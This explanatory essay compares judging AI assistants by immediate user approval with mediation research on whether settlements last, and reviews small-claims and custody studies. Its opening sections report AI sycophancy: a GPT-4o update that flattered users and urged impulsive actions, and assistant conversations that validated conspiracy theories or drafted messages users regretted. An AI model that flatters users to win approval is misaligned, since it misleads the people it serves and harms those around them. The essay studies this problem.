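# Judging AI assistance by delayed outcomes instead of momentary user approval

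## Approval, satisfaction and lasting benefit

AI assistants are conversational programs, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that answer questions, draft text and give advice. Developers train and grade them largely on what people think of an answer when they receive it. Approval signals, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a choice between two answers, are judgements that people give during the interaction or just after it. Some researchers argue that developers should also look at delayed outcomes, which are things that happen or that people report after they have had time to act on the help. Mediation, in which a neutral person helps people settle a dispute, can also be judged in both ways. Programmes commonly ask the parties for their opinion at the end of a session, and since around 1980 researchers have also followed up months later to ask what became of the settlement.

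Suppose two neighbours fall out over late-night music. They spend an afternoon with a mediator and go home with a written agreement that pleases them both. Within three months the music is back and they have stopped speaking to each other. Or suppose someone asks a chatbot what to write to a partner after a quarrel, gives the draft a thumbs-up and sends it, and a day later regrets sending it.

Both cases are realistic. Cheshire West and Chester Council, in north-west England, offers mediation to neighbours, and the written record they take away has no legal force. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence for the chatbot case. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and found a cluster of about 50 instances in which users had sent messages drafted or coached by Claude to romantic interests, relatives or former partners.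 Many of these users regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Such cases were very rare in the data, but the method could detect regret only when a user expressed it in the same conversation, so it missed anyone who left and had second thoughts the next day.

### Mediation and the exit survey

In a court case, a judge decides. *What is Arbitration?*, published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, defines arbitration as a private alternative in which the parties agree to submit their dispute to one or more arbitrators, who make a binding decision. A mediator cannot impose a solution, and the Singapore Convention on Mediation, a treaty on settlements of international commercial disputes, makes this part of the definition of a mediator. Mediators also don't give advice, according to *A guide to civil mediation*, which the British government publishes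 for England and Wales. They hear each side, often separately at first, and help them find terms that both can accept.

Most civil mediations in England and Wales end within a day. In Australia, sessions take around three to four hours, according to the Queensland Government's *How mediation works*. A signed civil settlement in England and Wales is a binding contract, while agreements in the Queensland programme are usually not legally binding.

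Exit satisfaction is what a party says about the mediation session and its result on leaving, and programmes usually collect it on a short form. On the Maine Judicial Branch's *Mediation Exit Survey*, parties rate eight statements from poor to very good, including that the mediator was neutral, that they felt safe enough to talk and that they would use mediation again. No item concerns the agreement. Most items measure procedural justice, the parties' sense that they were fairly heard and treated, whatever the result.

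California Courts' *Post Mediation Survey Forms* ask parties separately whether the mediator treated them fairly, how satisfied they are with the outcome and, regardless of the outcome, how satisfied they are with the whole experience. Parties who reached an agreement also rate how confident they are that the parties will keep it. That question comes closest to measuring a delayed outcome, but the answer is a prediction made just after agreeing to the terms. Courts have practical reasons for not following up later. RSI, an American organisation that works with court mediation programmes, developed model surveys because courts often lack the resources to get good information about how their programmes work.

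### How ratings become a training signal

An assistant starts as a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. Developers then adjust it in a stage called post-training. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the preference model, to score answers. The gap between two scores corresponds to how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other. In the reinforcement learning step, the assistant repeatedly answers new prompts, the preference model scores the answers, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

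The preference model stands in for the raters during the cycle, so nobody has to read the answers. It has learned which answers people chose on reading them, and it reflects what happened afterwards only to the extent that the raters guessed that correctly.

Training now involves much more than this recipe. Developers write long specifications or "constitutions" describing how the assistant should behave and generate training examples from them. They also use AI models as graders and set tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems or code that must pass tests. Human feedback is still central, as Sharma and colleagues note. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic described both post-training aimed at the values in its constitution and the use of paid workers who help improve its models through "preference selection".

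According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rewards its models' answers for being correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written specification, and also for being liked by users. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or flattered users without good reason. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

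In the same episode, approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Before the release, some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it appeared to like it. The company launched the update because of those positive signals and began to withdraw it within days. A developer could remove every approval signal from training and still let approval decide which version reaches the public.

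### Liking, judging, acting and benefiting

A person can like an interaction, judge the answer good, act on it and be better off as a result. Each of these can happen without the others, and much of the confusion about user satisfaction comes from treating a measurement of one as a measurement of all four.

A user may give a thumbs-up because the assistant was warm, because the answer seemed correct, or both, and the rating does not show which. In the feedback data that Sharma and colleagues examined, each rating also applied to a whole conversation, so it did not show which answer had prompted it. The Californian form avoids some of this ambiguity by separating the outcome from the experience.

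Judging an answer good is also different from acting on it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed eight people for two weeks with a browser extension that collected one rating just after a chatbot conversation and another when the participant opened an email that seemed related to it. One participant trusted ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy and passed it on to colleagues with complete confidence, until one of them explained that the policy was no longer in force. Another took attractions and hotels from a suggested itinerary but changed the schedule and consulted other services. A yes-or-no question about whether they followed the advice would have missed this partial use. In daily check-ins, participants reported agreement, influence and action separately, and they continued to agree with answers and act on them even when they felt less influence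 on their own thinking.

Being better off is the hardest of the four to observe. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that it might include less regret, steady progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. Good advice can still end badly through bad luck, and a person can be worse off without knowing it. Sharma and colleagues found users who had adopted conspiracy theories that the assistant validated, and who then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of them. Most of these users kept believing the theories, and conversations with signs of such adopted falsehoods received a thumbs-up more often than average. Such users might well give another thumbs-up if asked again a month later. So a later report of satisfaction, though a delayed outcome, is not the same as benefit.

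### The argument in five premises

The case for judging assistants by what happens later runs as follows.

1. Approval signals shape AI assistants.
2. These signals can part from later benefit: people sometimes approve of help that does them no good, or does them harm.
3. Later evidence, from after the person has had time to act, tracks benefit better.
4. Developers or researchers can collect that evidence and attribute it to the assistant at tolerable cost.
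5. Developers should therefore judge assistants by delayed outcomes, and perhaps train them on those outcomes.

The GPT-4o episode is good evidence for premise 1, but OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave approval relative to the other rewards.

Premise 2 has the widest support in recent writing. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use the term "alignment myopia" for a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to longer-term consequences. They trace this focus to the assumption that what users prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them and society over time. Sharma and colleagues searched real user conversations for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. All three groups had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than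 the baseline.

The researchers also tested a trained preference model, which can differ from raw user ratings. They built 360 artificial prompts to provoke troubling answers and selected the responses that one of Anthropic's preference models scored highest. The share of troubling answers changed little. Selecting by the model's scores did not reproduce the strong preference for such answers that users' ratings suggest, but it did not correct for it either.

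The word "can" in premise 2 also matters, because severe problems seem to be rare. The most common one in that study was severe distortion of beliefs, and fewer than one in a thousand conversations had the potential for it. Rates of severe problems were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Anderson and colleagues accept that immediate judgement works well when the user can see at once whether an explanation is clear or a program runs. The argument is strongest for advice about relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where the user can't tell right away whether the advice is good.

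Premise 3 makes a comparison that does not follow from premise 2. Even if approval is a poor guide, later judgement could be a worse one, because people may forget what they asked or blame the advice for bad luck. In the browser-extension study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, participants rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of them, and in 32 of those it fell, as expected. But the study had only eight participants, most of the captured use was homework, and trust was the only measure with a statistically significant change. One participant also said the repeated surveys had made them more conscious of the chatbot's overly affirming manner, so some of the decline may come from being asked twice.

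Even the advocates of change are cautious about premise 4. Anderson and colleagues observe that platforms rarely learn whether a conversation changed what the user did or helped with the original problem, and that feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the delay grows. Attributing an outcome to the assistance also requires estimating what would have happened without it, or with different help. For example, the neighbours might have made peace anyway, and the couple might have parted whatever the message said.

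The conclusion, premise 5, adds a value judgement to these factual claims, so someone could accept all of them and still hold that adults are entitled to an assistant that pleases them. Anderson and colleagues respond by proposing only an optional mode, in which the assistant may challenge users but must justify doing so and can be overruled. Even if measurements are good enough for comparing two versions of an assistant, they may be too scarce, or too easy to game, to serve as a reward in training.

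### What mediation can contribute, and where the analogy is weak

AI companies have a lot of approval data but little follow-up data. Mediation research has both, on a far smaller scale. In 1980 Royer Cook, Janice Roehl and David Sheppard evaluated three new Neighborhood Justice Centers, community mediation programmes in the United States, and interviewed at least one party in 1,301 cases about six months after first contact. According to RSI's summary, 84% of those who had mediated were satisfied with the process and 86% with the agreement, while between 69% and 90% reported that the other party had done what the agreement required.

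These group percentages do not show whether the satisfied parties were the ones whose settlements held. To find out, researchers have to compare each case's early result with its later one. A mediation study in Buffalo did this and found no link between short-term and long-term success. AI developers face the same measurement problem.

The analogy has limits, though. A mediation has two opposed parties, each with a reason to notice and report the other's failures. A chatbot user is usually alone, and the partner who receives the message never rates the draft, so harm to other people is more likely to go unrecorded than when both sides fill in a form. But a failed message may be better evidence about the assistant than a failed settlement is about the mediator. A settlement can collapse because one party breaks it, however well the session went, and the mediator gives no advice, whereas the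 assistant may have written every word the user sent.

Most mediations also end within a session or two, while people return to an assistant daily. Much of the harm that worries Denton and colleagues is cumulative, such as the loss of expertise that a year-long study found among cancer specialists who used AI. A follow-up on one conversation would miss this loss because no single conversation caused it.

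AI assistants also differ from mediators in how they are trained. A mediation programme may use exit surveys to maintain quality, but it doesn't adjust a mediator thousands of times to raise the survey score. Developers do something close to that with assistants, and this training rewards whatever wins approval, including flattery. Satisfaction might therefore be a tolerable guide in mediation but a bad one in AI, in which case the mediation evidence would understate the problem.

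A successful mediation usually produces a written agreement, so a researcher can return six months later and check whether each party kept to its terms. Most conversations with an AI assistant leave no such list, and someone has to decide afterwards what would have counted as success.

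## How researchers tell whether a settlement has held

A settlement is durable to the extent that it still governs what the parties do months or years later. Researchers can't observe durability directly, so they look for indirect evidence, such as a payment or a new court filing. The most obvious sign is compliance, or doing what the settlement requires, but compliance is different from durability. A party can comply grudgingly until the first chance to stop, and two parties can agree to replace their terms and have a better relationship as a result.

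Studies of mediation rely on six main measures.

| Measure | Who observes it | When | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported compliance | The party who owes something, or the party waiting for it | Usually weeks to months later | People may judge themselves kindly, and some instalments may not be due yet |
| Payment records | Whoever handles the money | From each due date | They cover only money, and miss cash that passes directly between the parties |
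| Return to court for enforcement | The court, in its case file | Often a year or more later | A creditor who gives up leaves a clean file |
| Renegotiation | The parties, or the court if they register the change | Over years | A change may mean breakdown or sensible adjustment |
| Quality of the relationship | Each party, by describing the other | Weeks to years later | Calm may only mean that one side always gives way |
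| New disputes | The parties, the police or a court | Months to years later | People who have cut off contact have little left to quarrel about |

Payment records would often show whether a settlement has held, but they are often missing. The Massachusetts courts studied in Wissler (1995), *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court*, kept no information on compliance, so Wissler had to ask the litigants.

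Litigants' answers are more reliable when the question is about a plain fact than when it asks them to rate behavior. For *What Difference Does ADR Make?*, Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter asked Maryland litigants some months after their case how well each side had followed through. On a five-point scale, people gave themselves 4.66 on average and the other party 3.66. Some of that gap may be real, since a plaintiff often has nothing to do except wait for the money, but some of it is probably self-flattery. For *Mediation in Small Claims Court*, McEwen and Maiman (1984) asked both sides in Maine a factual question, whether the defendant had paid all, some or none of the debt. The two accounts matched in 91% of 242 cases, and most of the mismatches arose because the defendant had paid between the two interviews.

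Court files don't depend on anyone's honesty, but they record a missed payment only if someone reports it. One judge in Maine warned litigants that collecting the debt was not the court's job and would take a separate procedure. If a plaintiff decides that $200 isn't worth another morning in court, the file looks the same as if the money had been paid.

### Payment in the Maine small claims courts

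McEwen and Maiman wanted to explain a result they had first reported in 1981. Defendants in Maine were almost twice as likely to pay in full after mediation as after adjudication, in which a judge hears the case and imposes a decision. The courts then handled claims of up to $800, and most mediation sessions lasted 20 to 40 minutes. If the parties agreed, they signed written terms, which the judge nearly always approved as the court's judgment. Mediated and imposed outcomes therefore had the same official status, so legal force can't explain the difference in payment.

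The researchers interviewed litigants from six courts four to eight weeks after the hearing. If a defendant had not yet paid in full, the researchers telephoned again 6 to 18 months after the case. In 316 cases the defendant owed money or, in a few, something else, such as the return of some doors. By the last interview, the results were as follows.

| How the case ended | Cases | Full compliance | Partial | None |
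|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement in mediation | 114 | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Settlement without a mediator | 29 | 48% | 38% | 14% |
| Trial after failed mediation | 36 | 61% | 14% | 25% |
| Trial without mediation | 137 | 45% | 20% | 35% |

The courts did not assign cases at random, so mediation may have attracted people who would have paid anyway, but there is little evidence that it did. Full compliance was 82% where the parties had chosen mediation and 78% where they felt that the court had given them no choice. If mediation had merely selected the reliable payers, defendants whose mediation failed should have paid least often. Instead, they paid more often than defendants who went straight to trial, largely because more of them were businesses.

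Part of McEwen and Maiman's explanation is that agreed settlements had different terms from judges' decisions. Of the settlements the parties agreed, with or without a mediator, 58% included instalments or immediate payment, compared with 27% of judges' decisions. Some settlements also required something of the plaintiff, such as repairing a faulty swimming pool before collecting the bill. Only 14 outcomes, most of them agreed, did this, and the defendant complied fully in every one.

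The rest of the explanation is consent itself. After adjusting for the terms, the size of the debt, the defendant's income and whether the defendant thought the outcome fair, the researchers still found that a judge's decision lowered the chance of any payment by about 11 percentage points. They argue that people who accept terms they could have refused feel responsible for them, want to act consistently with what they promised, and would be embarrassed to break a promise made in front of a witness. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure those feelings. They inferred them from the difference that remained after their adjustments. Consent also made no clear difference to whether defendants who had paid something went on to pay the rest, so its effect may weaken with time.

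Two details weaken the headline figures as evidence of durability. The defendant was to pay on the spot or the same day in 35% of the agreed settlements but only 9% of the judges' decisions, and payments made that quickly don't show whether an agreement lasts. Among the remaining cases, full compliance was 61% for agreed settlements and 44% for judges' decisions, a real but much smaller gap. Mediated settlements also averaged 55% of the original claim, compared with 80% for awards at trial, so a plaintiff "paid in full" under a settlement could have received much less money.

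### Later tests in Boston and Maryland

Neil Vidmar, who studied another small claims court, offered a rival explanation. Defendants who admit owing part of the money are more likely to settle in mediation, and may be more willing to pay because they accept the debt. Vidmar found higher compliance in mediated cases, but also in cases where defendants had admitted some liability, so it was hard to tell how much the mediator had contributed to compliance.

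Wissler tested both ideas in four Boston-area courts, interviewing litigants by telephone 6 to 12 weeks after their court date. Defendants had complied fully in 62% of mediated cases and 60% of cases that went straight to trial. They had paid nothing in 18% and 31% of these cases, respectively, but this difference was not statistically significant. Admitted liability did not predict payment either. The study therefore gave little support to the Maine result and did not support Vidmar's explanation of it.

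The Boston study's payment figures cover only 149 cases, and its response rates were very uneven. Wissler interviewed about 60% of litigants who had settled in mediation, but only 36% of the trial group in two courts and 16% in the other two. If defendants who had paid were more willing to talk, the trial group's payment record would look better than it was. Wissler answered that unpaid plaintiffs would have been just as keen to complain.

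Relationships followed a different pattern from payment. People who settled in mediation described the other party less harshly than before, while those whose mediation failed described them somewhat more harshly. But anger fell by a similar amount in all the groups, including those who had only a trial, so a researcher who asked only about anger would have seen no advantage for mediation.

Charkoudian and colleagues later made a broader comparison in Baltimore City and Montgomery County, Maryland. They studied alternative dispute resolution (ADR), which means resolving a case without a trial. In this programme it was mostly mediation, offered free on the day of the trial. For comparison, they recruited people with similar cases on days when no mediator was present. Because assignment was not random and people could decline ADR, the researchers also adjusted for differences such as the type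 of case and the length of the conflict.

They collected data on 461 participants on the day, including a few supporters who came with the parties. They tried to contact 402 for a follow-up and reached 166, on average a little over four months later. Those who had been through ADR were more likely to say that the outcome was working, and their attitudes to the other party had improved more, whether or not they had settled. But the follow-up missed almost three in five of the people they tried to contact, so good outcomes among those who answered are weak evidence about the rest.

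The court search at 12 months did not have that problem. Of 183 cases, 69 had returned to court. After adjustment, the estimated chance of a return was 21% for cases that had settled in ADR and 42% for all the others. This large difference partly reflects which people were able to agree. The other cases include people who tried ADR and failed, and the researchers could not establish whether those people returned less often than people who had never tried it. The researchers also counted appeals and requests to reopen the case as returns, and people are much more likely to file these after losing a trial than after reaching their own agreement.

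The advantage of ADR in the court files did not appear in the participants' own reports of trouble. Twenty of 162 said that new problems had arisen with the other party. When the researchers combined this answer with ratings of how well the other party had followed through, they found no significant effect of ADR. A study that used only one of these sources would have missed the discrepancy.

### Custody agreements that changed over twelve years

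A small claim can end with one payment, but separated parents may have to deal with each other until their children grow up. *Child Custody Mediation and Litigation* (Emery, Laumann-Billings and colleagues, 2001) followed such parents for 12 years. All the families had asked a Virginia court for a contested custody hearing. A coin flip decided whether the researchers offered each family mediation or left it to continue with the legal case (Emery, 2012, *Renegotiating Family Relationships*). Random assignment removes the main doubt about the Maine and Maryland figures, because neither the parents' temperament nor their wish to settle could influence which group they joined.

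The mediation group had 35 families and the litigation group had 36, and mediation took about six hours on average. Mediation and litigation produced similar agreements. According to Emery's workshop slides, *Child Custody Mediation*, the two groups did not differ in the number of days children spent with each parent or in the amount of child support, although joint legal custody was somewhat more common after mediation. Any later difference between the groups therefore came mostly from how the parents behaved after the settlement.

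Twelve years later, 30% of the parents in the mediation group who did not live with their children saw them at least once a week, compared with 9% in the litigation group. For weekly telephone calls, the figures were 54% and 13%. The parents who did live with the children had reason to judge their former partners harshly, but those in the mediation group rated them as more involved in discipline, important events and talking through problems than those in the litigation group did.

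Parents in the mediation group also changed their children's living arrangements more often, an average of 1.4 times over the 12 years compared with 0.3 times in the litigation group, according to the Resolution Systems Institute's summary of the study. If durability meant keeping to the original terms, mediation would look much less durable than litigation.

Emery and colleagues read most of the changes as signs of cooperation and flexibility. Their other results support this reading, since the absent parent stayed closer to the children without any increase in conflict between the adults. A schedule that suits a four-year-old will hardly suit a teenager, and one change in 12 years is not many. Emery calls a parenting plan a "living agreement" and tells mediators to welcome parents who come back to revise it. Too many changes may not be a good sign, however. The children's mental health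 did not differ between the groups overall, but it was significantly better in the mediation group once the researchers left out the few families with four or more changes. This is weak evidence because the researchers dropped those families after seeing the results, but it suggests that a researcher should separate occasional adjustments from constant upheaval.

An earlier custody study in Denver took the opposite approach and counted changes against mediation. It compared how many couples had asked a court to modify their order. The Resolution Systems Institute reports that 4% of couples who had settled in mediation did so, compared with 15% of the control group. The control group had 18 months in which to file and the mediated couples only 15, which makes mediation look slightly better. The more serious problem is that the count doesn't distinguish requests from parents who have agreed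 on something better from requests from parents who are fighting again.

Satisfaction followed a different course from contact in the Virginia study, falling over the years in both groups, especially among fathers. Fathers who mediated remained much more satisfied than fathers who litigated, but mothers in the two groups differed little. Someone who surveyed only the mothers might have concluded that mediation made almost no difference, even though many of their children were seeing their fathers every week.

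Random assignment makes this the strongest evidence in the section, but the study was small. Between a quarter and a third of the parents were missing from the 12-year follow-up. Emery had also designed the mediation method, and suggests that the mediators' enthusiasm may have contributed to the results. A hurried session in a busy court might achieve much less.

### Three hard cases

Emery describes a recently separated couple, Sheila and John. John keeps their two children after a weekend visit and tells Sheila he will bring them back only if she signs an agreement under which the children change homes every week. Suppose she signs, and the arrangement runs for years because she is afraid of what he would do if she challenged it. Researchers would find perfect compliance, an empty court file and no new disputes, so by all of these measures they would count her fearful compliance as success.

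Researchers have to ask about fear directly, where the other party can't hear. *Efficacy of family mediation and the role of family violence*, the plan for an Australian trial of family mediation, does this. Six months after mediation, interviewers ask each parent about the current care of the children and whether the former partner has made them feel intimidated or afraid. Milder pressure is also common. One plaintiff in Maine agreed to a settlement because "I was worn down". Among defendants who considered their agreed settlement unfair, 75% still complied in full, so compliance is poor evidence that someone thinks the terms are just.

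The opposite error is to judge a good settlement a failure because it later breaks down. Suppose a defendant agrees to pay $30 a month, pays for four months and then loses her job. McEwen and Maiman recognise that changed conditions can make an obligation heavier than anyone expected. They also point out that the longer an agreement runs, the easier it becomes to find an excuse for not complying in the other side's behaviour. A missed payment alone doesn't show which of these happened. In Maine, full compliance with agreed instalment plans was 31%, compared with 87% for agreed settlements without instalments, partly because some final payments were not yet due. Yet defendants with instalment plans were more likely to pay at least something. A court that judged its mediators on full payment alone would discourage the terms that poorer debtors can meet. It would do better to ask why the payments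 stopped and whether the two sides then agreed on new ones.

Finally, a settlement can suit both parties and harm someone who never signed it. Suppose Sheila and John both come to like the weekly exchange, while their son hates living out of a bag. Asking the parents won't reliably reveal this because, as Emery observes, each parent tends to see their own feelings in the children. A parent who has accepted the separation thinks the children are coping, while one who hasn't accepted it thinks they are devastated. Researchers therefore need a separate measure for the child. The Virginia study had one. Children in the mediation group had far more contact with the parent who had moved out, but overall their mental health was no better.

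How well a settlement's durability indicates benefit depends on what the settlement was for. In Boston, 84% of plaintiffs said that getting the money was an important reason for going to court, and the more they received, the more likely they were to feel that the dispute was really over. For them, compliance is most of the benefit, provided that the sum was fair. For parents, compliance may be only a start, and for someone living in fear, it may be part of the harm. This narrows premise 3, the claim that later evidence tracks benefit better than early approval. Later evidence can reveal that a settlement collapsed, which an exit survey cannot, but a settlement that lasted may still have been bad for someone.

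## Whether satisfaction at exit predicts a lasting settlement

Following up on settlements is slow and expensive. A court could skip it if exit surveys predicted which settlements would last. The most direct test of this is *Long-Term Success in Mediation* (1993), by Dean Pruitt and colleagues. They measured how each case looked on the day of mediation and how it had turned out months later, and checked whether the two were correlated.

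### Seventy-three sessions in New York State

The cases came from community mediation centres in Buffalo and Elmira, according to *Process and Outcome in Community Mediation* (Pruitt, 1995), although summaries often mention only Buffalo. Most began with one person's complaint against another, and each had a single session of about 75 minutes. The researchers recorded the sessions and classified what the disputants and the mediator did. They interviewed the disputants immediately afterwards and telephoned them four to eight months later.

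Of the 73 cases, 63 ended in agreement. The Resolution Systems Institute (RSI) reports that 59% of complainants and 62% of respondents (the people complained about) later said that the other side had complied. About three-quarters said that no new problems had developed. Equal numbers called their relationship with the other party pleasant and unpleasant. These three results were related, which gave the researchers some reason to treat them as aspects of long-term success.

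Short-term success did not predict a lasting settlement, but the term covered several things that an exit form might not ask about. *Disputant and Mediator Behaviors Affecting Short-Term Success in Mediation* (1992), a companion paper, lists them as whether the parties reached agreement, whether they achieved their goals, and how satisfied they were with the agreement and with the conduct of the hearing.

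The 1993 paper states its negative result most plainly for the quality of the agreements, meaning how well they solved the parties' immediate problems. Agreements that solved those problems well lasted no better than agreements that did not. Clear and workable terms didn't predict long-term success either, which is more surprising, since vague terms seem an obvious cause of later quarrels. The negative result also covers immediate satisfaction, which was one of the short-term measures. But the finding about quality is not itself a finding about satisfaction, because a person can be pleased with a poor deal or unhappy with a good one.

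What happened during the session was a better predictor. Settlements did better in the long run when the disputants had worked on the problem together, felt heard, and thought the procedure was fair. The researchers could judge joint problem solving from the sessions, but procedural justice is reported by the parties and is close to satisfaction with the conduct of the hearing. Exit interviews can therefore still be useful, since some of what people said about the process predicted the later result.

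Joint problem solving may also be partly a sign of an easier dispute. In the 1992 paper, it was less common where the conflict had already escalated before the hearing and more common where the disputants had a continuing relationship. A continuing relationship and the absence of earlier escalation could help a settlement last whatever the mediator did.

### How much a study of 63 agreements can rule out

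A study that fails to find a link has not shown that there is none. The power of a statistical test is the chance that it will detect a link of a given size if that link exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear link, and the power to detect one depends on its true size and the number of cases.

The calculation converts the correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), because z is nearly normally distributed across samples, with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). A two-sided test at the 5% level requires a result 1.96 standard errors from zero, and 80% power requires a further 0.84. With 63 cases, the smallest z the test will reliably detect is therefore (1.96 + 0.84) / √60, or about 0.36, which converts back to a correlation of about 0.35.

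The table applies the same formula to other correlations. To show their size, the second column compares compliance rates in the more satisfied and less satisfied halves, assuming 60% of parties comply overall.

| True correlation | Compliance in the more and less satisfied halves | Chance of detecting it with 63 cases | Cases needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 65% and 55% | 12% | 783 |
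| 0.20 | 70% and 50% | 35% | 194 |
| 0.30 | 75% and 45% | 67% | 85 |
| 0.35 | 77% and 43% | 81% | 62 |

A court would want to know about a gap between 70% and 50%, but a study of this size would fail to detect it about two times in three. The figures assume that the researchers reached every case at follow-up, and any cases they did not reach would lower the statistical power further.

The study is evidence against a strong link. If the observed correlation was close to zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.25. Satisfaction could still weakly predict durability, but it could hardly replace a follow-up.

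There is also reason to expect only a weak link between satisfaction and durability. The 1992 paper found that joint problem solving raised the chance of short-term success, and the 1993 paper found that it predicted long-term success. Suppose joint problem solving correlates at 0.3 with both satisfaction and durability, and nothing else connects the two. They would then correlate at 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3), and a researcher would need nearly a thousand cases to detect that reliably. Good sessions could therefore produce both satisfied parties and lasting settlements, even though a party's satisfaction would be a poor predictor of whether its settlement lasts.

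### Parents who gave their opinion twice

Several studies of separated parents give more support to exit satisfaction as a predictor, though most compare it with later satisfaction, not later conduct. The largest is the Judicial Council of California's *Client Feedback* (1994). California requires parents who can't agree on custody or visits to try mediation. Researchers surveyed parents from 1,388 families who did so in 1991 and re-interviewed 57% of those parents in a follow-up completed in 1993. Of the parents they reached, 816 had made their parenting plan in mediation and 716 in some other way.

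| Parents who agreed that | Mediated plan, at exit | Mediated plan, at follow-up | Other plan, at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan was fair | 87% | 68% | 55% |
| This was a good way to make a plan | 93% | 67% | 50% |
| The procedure helped them work together as parents | 79% | 55% | 34% |
| The plan would be, or had been, good for the children | 90% | 62% | 50% |

Satisfaction fell by 19 to 28 percentage points, but most parents with mediated plans still gave a favourable answer to every question. They were also more positive than the other parents, perhaps partly because their disputes were easier, although the two groups reported similar rates of violence, abuse and other severe family problems.

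The fall in the last row is the most useful for judging exit surveys, because parents answering that question at exit were making a forecast. Nine in ten predicted that the plan would be good for their children, and about six in ten later said it had been. So at least 28 in every 100 parents made a favourable prediction and later withdrew it. These are group percentages, so they don't show whether the parents who had doubts at exit were the ones whose plans turned out badly.

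Another result weakens the case for using satisfaction, even when it is measured at follow-up. Parents with mediated plans were 12 to 21 points more positive on the four statements in the table, but 46% of them reported problems sticking to the visiting schedule, compared with 44% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. A researcher who asked only for opinions would have concluded that mediated plans worked much better.

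In York County, Pennsylvania, parties to 169 family cases filled in a survey after mediation and another six to nine months later. The Resolution Systems Institute reports that their short-term and long-term satisfaction were related. This is good evidence that exit satisfaction is more than a passing mood. But both ratings are opinions, and a person who tends to give generous ratings will do so both times. Satisfaction also depended significantly on whether the parties had reached an agreement, which could raise both scores without making the agreement more durable.

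*Does Mediation Work?* (Meierding, 1993) reported the most favourable results. Among clients of a private divorce mediation centre in Ventura, California, almost 90% of the cases that settled every issue had no further court action, and satisfaction did not diminish over time. But people who use a private mediator and settle everything are probably unusually willing to cooperate. And because nearly everyone was satisfied and nearly every case stayed out of court, the study offers little evidence on whether dissatisfaction predicts a return to court.

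These few studies make up a large part of the record. Department of Justice Canada's *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes* is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies comparing mediation with other ways of handling a case. Fifteen of the pooled results concerned satisfaction with the outcome, and 11 concerned satisfaction with the process. Only five concerned compliance, all based on someone's perception of it, and only one concerned long-term satisfaction. The appendix gives the size of that single result as 0.15 in one place and 0.36 in another, so at least one figure is wrong.

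On average, mediation scored slightly higher on satisfaction with the outcome (effect size 0.10) and on compliance (0.16). These averages don't establish that satisfaction predicts compliance. They come from largely different sets of studies, and mediation could improve both without the satisfied parties being the ones who comply.

More recent studies of what happens after mediation often use court records. Rudd, Ogle and colleagues (2015), in *Child-Informed Mediation Study Follow-Up*, compared how often parents went back to court after different types of family mediation. Flynn and Kirgis (2025) used public records from 2019 to 2023 to study compliance with mediated agreements in the Justice Court of Missoula County, Montana. Records like these can cover every case cheaply, but they contain no exit ratings. To test whether satisfaction predicts durability, a court would have to put the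 case number on each exit rating form and keep the forms.

### Why high scores and lost participants can hide a link

Even a large study may fail to find a real link if nearly everyone gives the top rating at exit. Because of this ceiling effect, researchers can't use the ratings to tell a good session from an excellent one.

In the Californian figures, 90% of parents expected at exit that the plan would be good for their children, and 62% later agreed that it had been. Even if every parent who was content at follow-up had also been content at exit, the correlation between the two answers would be only 0.43, the highest these percentages allow. The 28% who changed their minds would have given the same "yes" at exit as the 62% who stayed content.

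Answers varied even less in a Massachusetts mediation programme for separated parents. According to the Resolution Systems Institute's *Family*, a collection of research summaries, 97% of parents in the year to June 2019 said they would use mediation again and 99% would recommend it. The programme had 150 completed surveys, so perhaps four or five parents said they would not use it again. That is too few to learn much about failed agreements by comparing them with the other parents.

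More specific questions to the same parents could show more change. Just after mediation, about two-thirds said it had reduced the conflict between them and the other parent. In interviews within four weeks, 53% said so. The share reporting better communication fell from 72% to 54%. Only 94 parents gave interviews, so part of the fall may reflect who answered, but asking only whether they would recommend mediation would not have revealed any of it.

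Attrition, the loss of participants between the first measurement and the follow-up, can hide a link between satisfaction and lasting settlement or create one. Suppose settlements hold for 60 of 100 satisfied parties and 40 of 100 dissatisfied parties. Half of the parties answer the follow-up, except that only a quarter of the dissatisfied parties whose settlements failed do so, because they are fed up with the court. Researchers then hear from 20 dissatisfied parties whose settlements held and 15 whose settlements failed. Settlements appear to last for 57% of the dissatisfied group and 60% of the satisfied group, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to three. If the satisfied parties whose settlements failed were the ones who answered less often, the gap would instead widen to 75% against 40%.

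Losses on this scale are normal. In a North Carolina study of mediation for minor criminal complaints, which RSI also summarises, researchers interviewed 237 of 810 complainants. Two 2016 studies from the Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts lost more than half of their participants between the exit survey and the later telephone call. *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* has follow-up answers from 114 of 269 people, and *What Works in Child Access Mediation* has them from 117 of 270.

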